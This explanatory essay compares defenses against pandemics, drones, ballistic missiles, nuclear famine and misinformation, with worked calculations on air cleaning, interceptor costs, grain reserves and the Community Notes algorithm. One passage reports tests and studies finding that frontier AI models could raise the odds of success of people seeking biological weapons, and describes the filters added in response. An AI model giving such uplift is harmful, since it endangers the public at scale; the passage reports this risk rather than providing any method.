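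Buterin hopes to cut the time a particle stays in the room from an hour to a minute, which means clearing the air 60 times an hour. Ordinary filters would be loud and expensive at that rate. Ultraviolet light is more promising. Conventional germicidal lamps can hurt eyes and skin, so installers point them at the air above people's heads. Far-UVC light has a shorter wavelength, about 222 nanometers. The outermost layers of the skin and eye absorb most of it, so the lamps can shine directly into an occupied room.

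In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, British and American researchers found that far-UVC lamps lowered the level of an airborne bacterium by 98%, equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour. Two years later, a Columbia University team put lamps in a room where staff cleaned mouse cages and found that the level of an airborne mouse virus fell by more than 99%. Both experiments measured live microbes in the air, not infections in people. The lamps also produce some ozone, so rooms still need ventilation, and there are no studies yet of exposure over many years.

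Evidence on actual infections is older and more mixed. Around 1940 William Wells, who pioneered the study of airborne infection, installed ultraviolet lamps above head height in schools near Philadelphia. During a measles epidemic, about 13% of susceptible children in classrooms with lamps caught the disease, compared with 54% in other classrooms. Later trials elsewhere found much smaller effects, apparently because children also infected each other on school buses and at home. A more recent trial put high-efficiency filters in residents' bedrooms in Australian care homes. Those with filters had fewer respiratory infections, but the difference was not statistically significant.

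The failures suggest that the share of rooms covered matters as much as the equipment. If half of all transmission happens in rooms with far-UVC lamps, and the lamps stop 98% of it there, R falls by about half. With filters that stop 70% of infections in the rooms that have them, 71% of transmission would have to happen in those rooms to halve R.

Partial air cleaning helps less against a very contagious pathogen than against ordinary flu, because people may breathe in far more virus than it takes to make them ill. In the standard model, someone who inhales three infectious doses has a 95% chance of infection. Removing two thirds of the virus leaves one dose, which still carries a 63% chance. Cleaning helps least at close range, where people breathe each other's air before any device can clean it.

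Few buildings have this protection. In 2023 the CDC began recommending at least five air changes an hour in occupied rooms, and ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling airborne infection. Both are voluntary in most places. Far-UVC lamps are on sale but rare. Buterin complained in 2024 that nobody was making sure every room had filters or ultraviolet light, even though experts agreed it should, and little has changed since.

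### Masks and respirators

A respirator such as an N95 filters out at least 95% of the particles in the air that passes through its material, but leaks around the edges let in more. Under American workplace rules, a well-fitted respirator is assumed to reduce a worker's exposure tenfold. Respirators also protect other people. Researchers at the University of Maryland had volunteers with Covid breathe into a collection device with and without masks, and reported in 2024 that an N95 held back 98% of the virus they exhaled.

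In an outbreak, the benefit of masks depends on how many people wear them. In the largest trial, which covered 600 villages in Bangladesh, free masks and reminders raised the share of people wearing masks properly from 13% to 42%. Symptomatic Covid infections fell by about 9%, and by about 11% in villages that received surgical masks. These reductions are small, but they came from a 29-point rise in the use of loose-fitting masks. The trial provides little evidence about what well-fitted respirators could do if most people wore them.

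Early in 2020 the US government's stockpile held only about 12 million N95s, around 1% of what officials expected to need in a year of a severe pandemic. The government has since bought many more, mainly for health workers, but most households probably own none. Reusable respirators with rubber seals and replaceable filters would be easier to stockpile, because each one can last for months of daily use.

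### Tests, drugs and vaccines

Rapid tests can show people that they are infected so they can stay away from others. A 2022 review by Cochrane, an organization that pools medical trials, found that rapid Covid tests detected 73% of infections in people with symptoms and 55% in people without. Repeated testing catches more. The bigger problem with a new disease is delay. Americans could not buy a home Covid test without a prescription until almost a year after scientists published the virus's genome. In March 2025 the US government stopped mailing free tests.

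Some drugs can prevent illness after exposure. In a trial reported in 2025, people living with someone who had Covid took the antiviral ensitrelvir or a placebo. About 3% of the drug group developed Covid within ten days, compared with 9% of the placebo group. Few diseases have such a drug, and none would be ready when a newly engineered pathogen first appeared.

Vaccines are the strongest layer of defense when they block infection. Two doses of measles vaccine prevent about 97% of cases. Covid vaccines prevented far more severe illness than transmission. Researchers hope nasal vaccines will prevent transmission better because they build immunity where the virus enters. China and India authorized nasal or inhaled Covid vaccines in 2022, but good evidence that these stop transmission is lacking. Buterin also likes nasal vaccines because people could take them without a nurse and simpler recipes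 might let many small sites make them.

Speed is the other limit. The first volunteer received an mRNA vaccine against Covid about two months after the virus's genome was published, but authorization took eleven months. The 100 Days Mission, an international effort, aims to cut that to 100 days.

The United States has moved backward on biological defense. In May 2025 the health department canceled more than $700 million in awards to Moderna for pandemic flu vaccines, and that August it ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It put $500 million into an older method that uses inactivated whole viruses, which may give broader protection but takes longer to adapt to a new pathogen. In February the think tank CSIS called for a White House office with authority over biodefense budgets and for an end to the decline of American biodefense, in a report republished by The Republic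 of Agora (2026).

### Buterin's worst case

Buterin asked 80,000 Hours to imagine a "super plague" with an R of 18, a death rate of 45% and a long incubation period. Today, he said, it would reach every major city before anyone worked out what to do. In the future he hopes for, clean air alone halves R to 9 "or even less" without anyone changing their behavior. At an R of 9, the outbreak would still grow ninefold with each round of infection, so other defenses would have to stop more than about 89% of the remaining transmission to bring R below 1.

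When protective layers work independently, the fractions of transmission they let through multiply. If one layer stops half of transmission and another stops half of what remains, a quarter gets through. Respirators act twice, filtering what one person breathes out and what another breathes in. If a share c of people wear respirators that stop 80% in each direction, the fraction of transmission that gets through is (1 − 0.8c)², or about one ninth when c is 83%.

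The table combines respirators with three other measures, using invented but plausible figures:

- Testing stops 37% of transmission. This assumes that 70% of people test regularly, the tests catch 75% of infections, and those who test positive then isolate early enough to prevent 70% of their onward infections.
- A weak vaccine, which 80% of people take, cuts each person's part in transmission by 40%.
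- A strong vaccine, also with 80% coverage, cuts it by 90%.

| Layers in use | Transmission stopped | R with clean air (starts at 9) | R without clean air (starts at 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong vaccine | 72% | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Respirators, 60% of people | 73% | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Respirators, 60%, and testing | 83% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Respirators, 60%, testing and weak vaccine | 88% | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| Respirators, 75%, and testing | 90% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
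| Respirators, 85% | 90% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Respirators, 60%, and strong vaccine | 92% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Respirators, 60%, testing and strong vaccine | 95% | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The 60% compliance in Buterin's fictional 2042 outbreak would not be enough here without a strong vaccine. No single layer is a realistic answer either. A strong vaccine alone would need 99% coverage, and testing alone would not be enough even if everyone took part. Of the four combinations that work, only the last row would still get below 1 without clean air.

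These figures make defense look easier than it is, because people don't wear respirators at home. Suppose each person who brings the infection home infects nine people, one relative and eight outsiders. The relative could also infect eight outsiders, so one infected household would lead to 16 more. To keep the outbreak from growing, the layers outside the home would have to stop about 94% of transmission. If respirators were the only layer, 94% of people would have to wear them. Moving infected people out of the home early or running filters in bedrooms would help.

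Timing matters as much as coverage. With a long incubation period, one round of infection might take ten days. At an R of 9, 100 cases could in principle become billions in eight rounds, or 80 days, so even a vaccine that met the 100-day target would come too late. Respirators for 60% of people plus testing would bring R to 1.5. After 100 days, about 5,800 people would be catching the disease each round, and the strong vaccine could end the outbreak. The defenders' chances depend on protection that is already in buildings and cupboards on the first day and can slow the spread until the vaccine arrives.

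### The case that attackers have the advantage

Amodei thinks the defenders' prospects are poor. Like Moulange, he contrasts a pathogen, which spreads by itself, with defenses, which people have to organize. He warns that "unless the response is lightning quick," much of the harm comes before detection, vaccination and treatment can reach enough people. He still supports monitoring, air purification, better protective equipment and fast vaccines, but concludes that the main protection for now must be preventing attacks, including by keeping AI models from helping with weapons.

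Amodei worries most that AI could give people who want to release a plague the skill to do it, which they have usually lacked. Until now, the people with that skill have usually been trained scientists with careers to lose. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas, and the company responded with filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. In some models, the filters add nearly 5% to the cost of answering users. Amodei doubts that every company will keep paying for them without a law requiring it.

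Brent and McKelvey (2025) of RAND also concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users. According to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), people with modest scientific training wrote significantly stronger plans in controlled trials when they had a frontier model. A plan is still far from a working weapon, because laboratory work often fails for reasons that written advice can't fix. Amodei expects AI to help with laboratory work too, by solving problems as they arise over weeks.

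Scharfman and Strahle add that the AI that helps an attacker improves every few months, while factories, laboratories and ventilation systems take years to build. They also think engineers could free a pathogen from the trade-offs that limit natural ones, such as the one between killing quickly and spreading widely. International law offers little help. The unit that supports the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has four staff and $2.2 million a year, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons program for two decades after signing.

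Kaelber (2026), a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, takes a more moderate view in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. He accepts that AI lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, and that laboratories have already grown viruses designed by AI. But he denies that AI can invent a wholly new virus, or that anyone can make one without the biology supply chain. He thinks the best preparation is being able to stop pandemics of known viruses. Amodei himself gives another reason for hope, that few of the people who want to kill at random have the patience for months of laboratory work. He calls this "very flimsy protection," and he is right not to rely on it, since a single exception could be enough.

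### Defenses that work against any pathogen

The argument that offense has the advantage is stronger against defenses that begin after an attack than against those already in place. Ultraviolet light damages the proteins and genetic material that every virus needs, and filters remove particles according to their size, so altering a virus to escape a vaccine does not by itself help it escape a filter. Clean air also protects people without a diagnosis, public trust or any decision on their part, and it prevents colds and flu in ordinary years. Respirators have most of the same advantages, but people have to wear them.

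This reply doesn't remove the asymmetry. Clean air does nothing against a disease that spreads through food, water, insects or touch, and the equipment would take years to install widely. Buildings also don't get cheaper as fast as AI does. But a germicidal lamp protects a room for years once installed, while an attacker has to succeed anew with each pathogen. RAND (2025) estimates how well physical protection could help civilians survive the worst biological scenarios, and describes its estimates as a first attempt that others should check.

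Current policy gives this layer little weight. The Belfer Center proposes "deterrence by resilience," the idea that attackers are less likely to strike if they expect to fail. Its main recommendations include mandatory DNA screening, nationwide monitoring, tools for tracing a pathogen to its source, and a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in an emergency. They also include money for protective equipment, tests and vaccines, but nothing on indoor air.

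A RAND report led by Steph Guerra, also from August, focuses on preventing a release and considers only disasters at least ten times worse than Covid. It sorts attackers into six types, from a poorly funded individual to a state nearly as advanced as the United States, and matches them with nine safeguards. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains the main trade-off: withholding information and materials may stop a lone attacker but not a state, which the United States has to deter. Several of the safeguards are weaker if the United States acts alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build.

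In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed." She wants to limit the most easily misused biological data to legitimate scientists while leaving most research open. In *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, she urges governments to build the layers of defense before an attack shows they are necessary.

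The US Army is planning for the case where prevention fails. It wants to be able to "deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment" by 2035, according to Tucker (2026), in *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to 'fight through' it*. The plan covers soldiers, but there is no comparable target for civilians.

AI companies are trying to speed up the medical side. In May, OpenAI began giving vetted developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). OpenAI calls the program defensive acceleration, and it follows Moulange's advice to put vetted defenders first. Their head start with the model was short, because eligible organizations worldwide have been able to apply for it since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). A better model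 can shorten vaccine and drug design, but much of the eleven months that Covid vaccines took went into trials and manufacturing, which AI speeds up much less.

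## Physical defense: shields, drones and infrastructure that survives attack

Physical defense can mean stopping a weapon before it lands, as air defenses and missile shields do, or surviving its effects with the help of local power supplies, backup communications and stored food. Buterin prefers resilience to shields, partly because resilience is hard to turn into a weapon.

Buterin is more cautious about military technology because weapons outlast the causes people build them for. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes someone who enters the field because of the war in Ukraine and finds, a year later, that "something completely different is happening in Gaza." Yet he also admires how Ukraine, with almost no navy, cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Ukraine used drone boats to defend itself, but an aggressor could use them just as easily. Both sides can use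 civilian equipment too. Russian troops used terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, until early this year, when the company cut off those that Ukraine had not registered.

Resilience can't replace air defense, however. Generators and food stores help a city endure a bombardment but don't end it, and repair crews can't keep up if every new transformer is hit within weeks. How much a country can rely on stopping weapons depends largely on price.

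### The price of stopping a drone

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one attacking unit, divided by what that unit cost the attacker. The defender's spending is the price of one interceptor times the average number needed for a hit. A high ratio is bad for the defender, unlike a high figure for the offense-defense balance, which favors the defender.

The Shahed, a slow, propeller-driven attack drone that Iran designed and Russia now builds in large numbers, made this ratio famous. Most estimates of its price fall between $20,000 and $50,000. The table uses $35,000, along with rough public prices for the other weapons and assumed numbers of shots.

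| Attacking weapon | Interceptor | Shots per hit | Cost to stop one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed drone, $35,000 | Patriot missile, $4 million | 1 | $4 million | 114 |
| Shahed drone, $35,000 | AMRAAM missile, $1 million | 1 | $1 million | 29 |
| Shahed drone, $35,000 | Interceptor drone, $2,500 | 4 | $10,000 | 0.3 |
| Iskander ballistic missile, $3 million | Patriot missile, $4 million | 2 | $8 million | 2.7 |

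Firing a $4 million missile at a much cheaper Shahed is worthwhile if the drone is about to hit a $10 million transformer that takes two years to replace. But the defender can run out of missiles if the attacker keeps launching drones. Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in 2025. Lockheed Martin delivered about 600 of the newest Patriot missiles that year to all its customers, so even a country with unlimited money could not have bought enough.

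Other conflicts have followed the same pattern. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO fighter jets fired missiles costing several hundred thousand dollars at aircraft made partly of plywood and foam. In June 2025, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, American forces helping to defend Israel fired about 150 THAAD interceptors, which cost nearly $13 million each. That was about a quarter of all the THAAD interceptors the United States had ever bought.

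### Cheap interceptors and lasers

Ukraine responded by building drones that intercept Shahed drones. An operator steers a small, fast aircraft into the Shahed, usually after radar has found it. By the start of 2026, Ukrainian factories were making roughly a thousand interceptors a day, and officials credited the interceptors with most of the Shaheds brought down around Kyiv. Poland and Romania have deployed Merops, an American system whose interceptors cost about $15,000 each.

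Interceptor drones that cost $2,500 have shifted the advantage toward defense. Russia sends many decoys without explosives to exhaust Ukraine's missiles, but at that price Ukraine can afford to chase every target. It still spends less than Russia even if four in five interceptors miss. The shift is recent and may not last, since Russia has begun using jet-powered Shaheds that are harder to catch. Operators can't rely on their cameras in bad weather. Each crew also protects only a small area, so covering a whole country takes thousands of trained people as well as cheap interceptors.

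Lasers could lower the cost further. Israel's military received its first operational Iron Beam, a laser that burns through rockets and drones at short range, in December 2025. Britain plans to put a similar weapon, DragonFire, on a warship by 2027. Their makers advertise a few dollars of electricity per shot, but that excludes the cost of the laser itself. A laser that cost $30 million and lasted ten years would cost $150,000 per drone if it shot down 20 a year, over four times the price of a Shahed, but only $3,000 per drone if it shot down 1,000 a year. Lasers therefore suit places under constant attack, though clouds and dust weaken the beam.

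Neither technology does much against ballistic missiles, which arrive at several times the speed of sound. Ukraine still depends on Patriot to intercept them, with varying success. According to one analysis of Ukrainian air force figures, the share of ballistic missiles intercepted fell from 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September, after Russia apparently changed how its missiles maneuver just before impact.

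### Golden Dome

The United States wants to extend this kind of protection to its entire territory. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. The program's planners accept the logic of the cost-exchange ratio. Their strategy, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The Costly Illusion of the Golden Dome*, describes using a limited supply of multi-million-dollar interceptors against cheaper threats as "economically untenable." General Michael Guetlein, who leads the program, has called interception from space "an economics, scalability problem" rather than a physics problem, according to Norsk Luftvern's *Golden Dome* (2026).

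CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, estimated that a shield broadly meeting the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon's estimate is $185 billion. Part of the gap arises because the Pentagon's figure covers only ten years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The Pentagon may also be planning a smaller system, or expecting other military budgets to pay for some of it. Guetlein objects that outsiders are guessing at a largely classified design. CBO acknowledges that it had to devise its own because the Pentagon had released no details.

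Golden Dome's secrecy has not helped it in Congress. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the Congressional Budget Office got its first briefing from the Golden Dome office five days before a Senate hearing in September. Senator Angus King concluded from the estimates that nationwide coverage was "not in the cards" and asked, "who is protected and who isn't?" The program received $24.4 billion last year and has asked for $17.5 billion this year.

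### Decoys and multiple warheads

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its engines for three to five minutes, coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and releases warheads that fall through the atmosphere in under a minute. The current American defense has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that target the coasting phase. These interceptors succeeded in 55% of tests that were "scripted" and "designed for success," according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion* (2025), which takes the figure from the American Physical Society.

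Suppose North Korea fires ten missiles with one warhead each, and the defense sends four interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor has an independent 55% chance of destroying its target, a warhead survives all four about 4% of the time. The chance of stopping all ten is then 0.96 to the tenth power, or about 66%. So there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one warhead gets through, and the defense has used 40 of its 44 interceptors.

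That calculation is optimistic, because the interceptors' failures would probably not be independent. In space there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon decoy travels alongside a warhead at the same speed. If a decoy fools one interceptor, it will probably fool the other three. In *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (Defense One, 2026), two MIT physicists argue that any country able to build a long-range missile and a nuclear warhead can also build decoys. Even a missile without decoys releases debris, such as spent rocket stages and fuel tanks, that a sensor has to tell apart from the warhead, according to a scientific panel's summary published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

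Missiles with multiple warheads are even harder to defend against. Russia's SS-18 carries ten, so at four interceptors per warhead, one SS-18 would use up nearly the whole American stock. Building more interceptors doesn't help much at current prices. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) report in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that the SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-launched interceptor that CBO's design would also use on land, costs about $30 million. At four interceptors per target, the defender has to spend $120 million on every object it can't rule out as a warhead, including balloon decoys.

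### Hitting missiles while they climb

A defense can avoid decoys by destroying the missile before it releases anything. The missile's bright exhaust is easy to see during those first minutes, but the interceptor must already be close. For launch sites deep inside Russia or China, that means putting interceptors in orbit, where they can't stay over one place, so most of them will be too far away at any moment.

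Lair and colleagues calculated how many satellites this takes, using a method from 1990. If a missile burns for 100 seconds and the defense needs 30 seconds to detect the launch and decide whether to fire, an interceptor flying at 4 kilometers per second can travel 280 kilometers in the remaining 70 seconds. A circle of that radius covers about 1/2,070 of the Earth's surface. The satellites need to patrol only the band between the latitude of northern North Korea and the same latitude south of the equator, which is 68% of the surface. So it takes about 1,400 satellites to keep one within reach of a single missile, and four times as many for four missiles fired together from the same base.

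| Launch site | Missiles | Burn time | Interceptors in orbit | Initial cost | Replacement per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean base | 4 | 100 seconds | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Chinese silo field | 110 | 190 seconds | 27,319 | $118 billion | $24 billion |
| Russian silo field | 34 | 245 seconds | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

All three cases assume the same interceptor speed and decision time. North Korea doesn't have a missile that burns out in 100 seconds, and Lair and colleagues chose that figure to show how much burn time matters. The Russian case looks easy partly because it gives the defense another 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time the missile may have released most of its warheads. None of the constellations includes a spare interceptor in case one misses.

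The costs in the table are also a minimum, since they are based on $1.3 million per interceptor. CBO assumes $22 million per satellite, which would put the satellites for the one Chinese silo field at about $600 billion. Cheaper rockets will not lower that total much. CBO already assumes launch prices well below today's, and launches make up less than 5% of the space layer's cost, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*.

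CBO's own design puts 7,800 interceptors in orbit, enough to engage ten ICBMs at once. It would cost $743 billion over 20 years, mainly because drag from the thin upper atmosphere brings each interceptor down after about five years, so the Pentagon would have to buy roughly 30,000. If an adversary added one more missile at the same site, the defender would need about 780 more interceptors, which would cost $17 billion before any replacements. Even if the missile cost $200 million, the defender would spend about 86 times as much as the attacker. That is close to the ratio for shooting Patriots at Shaheds, but the sums are in the billions, and nobody has an equivalent of the $2,500 interceptor drone.

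CBO's figures may still be optimistic. Lair and colleagues infer that CBO allowed about 15 seconds between launch and response, which would leave no time for a human decision and might lead the system to attack a peaceful space launch. The MIT physicists think stopping ten missiles would take tens of thousands of satellites, and stopping a full Russian or Chinese attack would take hundreds of thousands. They also expect adversaries to respond by building faster-burning missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union showed they could do during the Cold War.

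If an interceptor destroys a missile's booster but not its warhead, the warhead continues on a shorter path and may explode in a country the attacker wasn't aiming at. Attackers can also avoid the shield by using cruise missiles, underwater vehicles, or short-range missiles fired from ships near the coast.

Supporters reply that doing nothing is worse. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute think tank argues that drones, missiles and spacecraft have ended the protection America got from its oceans. Patriot and THAAD work, he writes, but cover only a couple of hundred miles. He sees space-based interceptors as necessary because no existing system has both continental reach and high capacity. CBO also expects its design to be far more capable than today's defenses, and able to fully engage an attack by a country such as North Korea. Even a partial shield could save a city from a single missile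 launched by accident.

But a shield against nuclear weapons must be nearly perfect to protect decisively, since one warhead over a major American city could kill a million people, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Rivals also respond to even a partial shield right away by building more weapons. The United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defense in 65 years, and the society's physicists expect the country's ability to stop even North Korean ICBMs to stay low for another 15 years.

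That forecast predates this year's advances in AI, which may help sensors tell warheads from decoys but would also help people design better decoys. Software can do little to reduce the number of satellites needed, which depends mainly on how far an interceptor can fly while the missile's engines burn. In the North Korean example, stopping four missiles would still take about 2,800 interceptors even if the decision time fell from 30 seconds to zero.

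### Power and communications that survive

Ukraine also shows why Buterin emphasizes infrastructure. Between March and June 2024, Russian strikes took out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half the country's peak winter demand. A few dozen large power stations and substations supplied most of the electricity, so Russia knew which sites to target. Ukraine has since built concrete shelters around key transformers and spread small gas-fired generators among its towns.

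Buterin wants a "Starlink of electricity," in which every home and village has its own solar power. This would make the power supply harder to destroy, because a $3 million missile aimed at one roof would cut off few people. Local supply would also keep working if hackers shut down the grid. Panels and batteries are now cheap enough that people buy them for reasons unrelated to war. In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, largely because grid power was expensive and unreliable.

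Most rooftop systems would not help in a blackout, however, because they switch off when the grid fails to avoid electrocuting repair crews. They keep working only if the owner has paid for a battery and a switch that disconnects the house. A kit that keeps a refrigerator, lights and a phone running might cost $5,000. At that price, equipping all 130 million American households would cost $650 billion, about half as much as CBO's shield. Starting with waterworks, hospitals and phone masts would cost far less, and each serves many people.

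Satellite internet is much further along. Ukraine has tens of thousands of Starlink terminals, which cost a few hundred dollars each and kept hospitals and military units connected after Russia destroyed cables and masts. Starlink has more than 10,000 satellites, so destroying a few would have little effect. But SpaceX runs them all, and a software failure in July 2025 cut off users worldwide for more than two hours. Like interceptors, the satellites fall out of orbit after about five years, so the network would slowly disappear if a catastrophe stopped rocket launches. Starlink removes the dependence on local infrastructure that Buterin worries about but creates a dependence on SpaceX, which fits poorly with d/acc's aim of decentralized defenses.

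### Would most victims of a nuclear war starve?

Buterin's case for resilience rests on his claim that broken supply chains would cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war, a point on which he told 80,000 Hours "basically everyone agrees." The best-known modeling supports him on the numbers but gives a different cause.

In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, estimated in *Nature Food* how many people each country could still feed if international food trade stopped and soot from burning cities rose into the upper atmosphere, blocking sunlight for years. The team put the resulting weather into models of crops, pasture and fisheries.

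| War | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In all three cases, hunger accounts for at least 90% of the victims. The main cause is failed harvests, and the end of trade makes the hunger worse. Growing food locally is therefore not enough of a remedy, because a village that feeds itself would also lose its crops to the cold.

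The estimate depends on how much soot rises high enough to change the climate. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war with 100 small weapons and found that most of the soot stayed too low to have much effect. Allies of the Rutgers group replied that the simulated neighborhood, a suburb, contained too little fuel. Nobody can test this safely, and the answer could change the estimated death toll by billions.

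Even if a nuclear war didn't darken the sky, farms would lose much of their fuel, fertilizer and pesticide. A 2024 study by disaster-preparedness researchers estimated that yields of the world's main crops would fall by about a third to a half once stocks ran out. This is much closer to what Buterin means by supply disruption. The world grows much more grain than people eat directly, so a loss of that size wouldn't have to cause famine if countries kept trading and fed less grain to animals. His claim therefore holds for a large war under most assumptions, but not for a single nuclear strike, where blast, fire and radiation would cause most of the deaths.

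### Stored food and food without sunlight

World grain stocks equal about 30% of a year's use, or less than four months. People eat a little over 40% of the grain used each year, and most of the rest goes to animals and fuel. If people ate all the stocks, they would last around eight months. China holds about half of the stocks, and its officials say its rice and wheat would last more than a year. Switzerland and Finland require reserves that would last several months. Most countries have no plan on this scale.

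Storing more grain would be cheap compared with a missile shield. A person needs about 225 kilograms of wheat for a year's calories. At $250 a ton, that is $56 per person, or $19 billion for the whole American population, under 2% of CBO's estimate for Golden Dome. The true cost would be higher because the reserve would need silos and regular replacement of old grain, and people can't live well on wheat alone. The total, 77 million tons, is about one and a half American wheat harvests, and buying it quickly would raise prices for the world's poor, so the government could build up the reserve over ten years.

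A year's grain would give people time to start producing food in other ways during a nuclear winter, when harvests might take a decade to recover. David Denkenberger, an engineer who founded the organization ALLFED to work on such alternatives, has studied food sources that need little or no sunlight. Paper mills could turn wood into sugar. Bacteria can grow on natural gas, and a factory in China already makes 20,000 tons of them a year as fish feed, though that would supply enough calories for only about 100,000 people. Seaweed grows in cool, dim water, and a 2024 study estimated that farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's food calories within nine to fourteen months. Because of its iodine, seaweed could make up only about 15% of what people eat, so much of it would have to replace grain in animal feed and fuel.

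These are mostly estimates from models and small trials. In a talk on *Resilience to Global Catastrophes*, Denkenberger and Yesh (2024) said that little work had been done on resilience to nuclear war or extreme pandemics, and proposed low-cost preparations such as pilot plants and backup satellite communications. Almost no government pays for them. ALLFED's researchers find that much of the starvation could be avoided if countries adapted quickly and kept trading, but this would be hard for countries that have just been at war. Solar panels would also do poorly, since the largest war could cut sunlight by more than half at its worst.

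If the Rutgers figures are roughly right, famine would kill more people than any other effect of a nuclear war, and food reserves and sunless food would address it at a small fraction of the cost of a shield. They would not save the 27 million to 360 million people who would die from the explosions themselves. Shelters would save some of those exposed to fallout, and Switzerland has places for its entire population, but few people close to a blast would live to use them. An expensive shield might stop a handful of missiles, but CBO says its own design "would be overwhelmed by a full-scale attack" by Russia or China, and no foreseeable technology would change that. The only protection against the direct effects of a large nuclear attack is to prevent the attack.

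## Information defense: protection when people disagree about who is attacking

In the other three domains, defenders can count their successes, such as machines patched or drones stopped before they reach a transformer. Information defense has no count that everyone accepts. Suppose a popular post warns that a new election law will stop a million people from voting. Critics call it a lie meant to frighten people, the author calls it a fair warning, and the real number depends on assumptions that experts dispute. People have to agree on whether an attack took place before they can work out the offense-defense balance.

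False alarms also do more harm in information defense. An air filter that cleans harmless air wastes a little electricity, but a warning attached to a true post misleads readers and gives them a reason to ignore the next warning. Professional fact-checkers already face this distrust. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, cite surveys in which 70% of Republicans and half of all American adults thought that fact-checkers were biased.

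Buterin therefore rejects any authority that decides what is true. In *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023), he argues that it is better to leave ten misleading posts uncorrected than to attach one unfair note, because few institutions have the respect of both sides and those that do can easily lose it. He thinks a system that corrected fewer than one misleading post in a hundred would still be valuable, because it would remind people that convincing posts can be wrong. This standard is very different from the one for vaccination, where reaching one person in a hundred would do almost nothing.

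### How Community Notes chooses what to show

X began testing Community Notes in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful" (recorded as 1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted or tested similar systems, and Meta ended its professional fact-checking program in the United States.

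A simple vote would let the larger or more active side win. X's algorithm instead treats each rating as the sum of four parts:

predicted rating = general mood + rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's polarity × note's polarity)

The general mood is how favorably people rate notes overall. Friendliness is a rater's tendency to approve, so praise from someone who likes everything counts for little. Polarity is a rater's or note's position on the main line of disagreement among raters, which in English-language data runs roughly from left (negative) to right (positive). The product of the two polarities is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

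The software gets no labels for who is on the left or the right. It starts with guesses for all these values and adjusts them until the predicted ratings match the real ones as closely as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), X then shows a note to everyone if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its polarity is between −0.5 and 0.5.

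The table compares two invented notes. To keep the arithmetic simple, the general mood is 0.3, every rater has a friendliness of 0, right-leaning raters have a polarity of +1 and left-leaning raters −1, and there is no penalty for extreme values.

| | Partisan note | Note with support from both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning raters who approve | 81 of 90 | 15 of 20 |
| Left-leaning raters who approve | 1 of 10 | 15 of 20 |
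| All raters who approve | 82 of 100 | 30 of 40 |
| Helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Polarity | 0.4 | 0 |
| Result | Hidden | Shown |

The partisan note's ratings average 0.9 on the right and 0.1 on the left. With a baseline of 0.3, a helpfulness of 0.2 and a polarity of 0.4 reproduce both averages, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1. The other note averages 0.75 on both sides, which corresponds to a helpfulness of 0.45 and no polarity. The partisan note has more votes and a higher approval rate, but its polarity accounts for most of that support. The ten left-leaning raters affect its helpfulness score as much as the ninety on the right.

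Buterin tested the same idea with his own simplified version of the algorithm. He simulated some notes that pleased one side and left the other indifferent, and others that delighted one side and annoyed the other. Both kinds had the same average rating, but the first scored 0.30 for helpfulness and the second 0.22.

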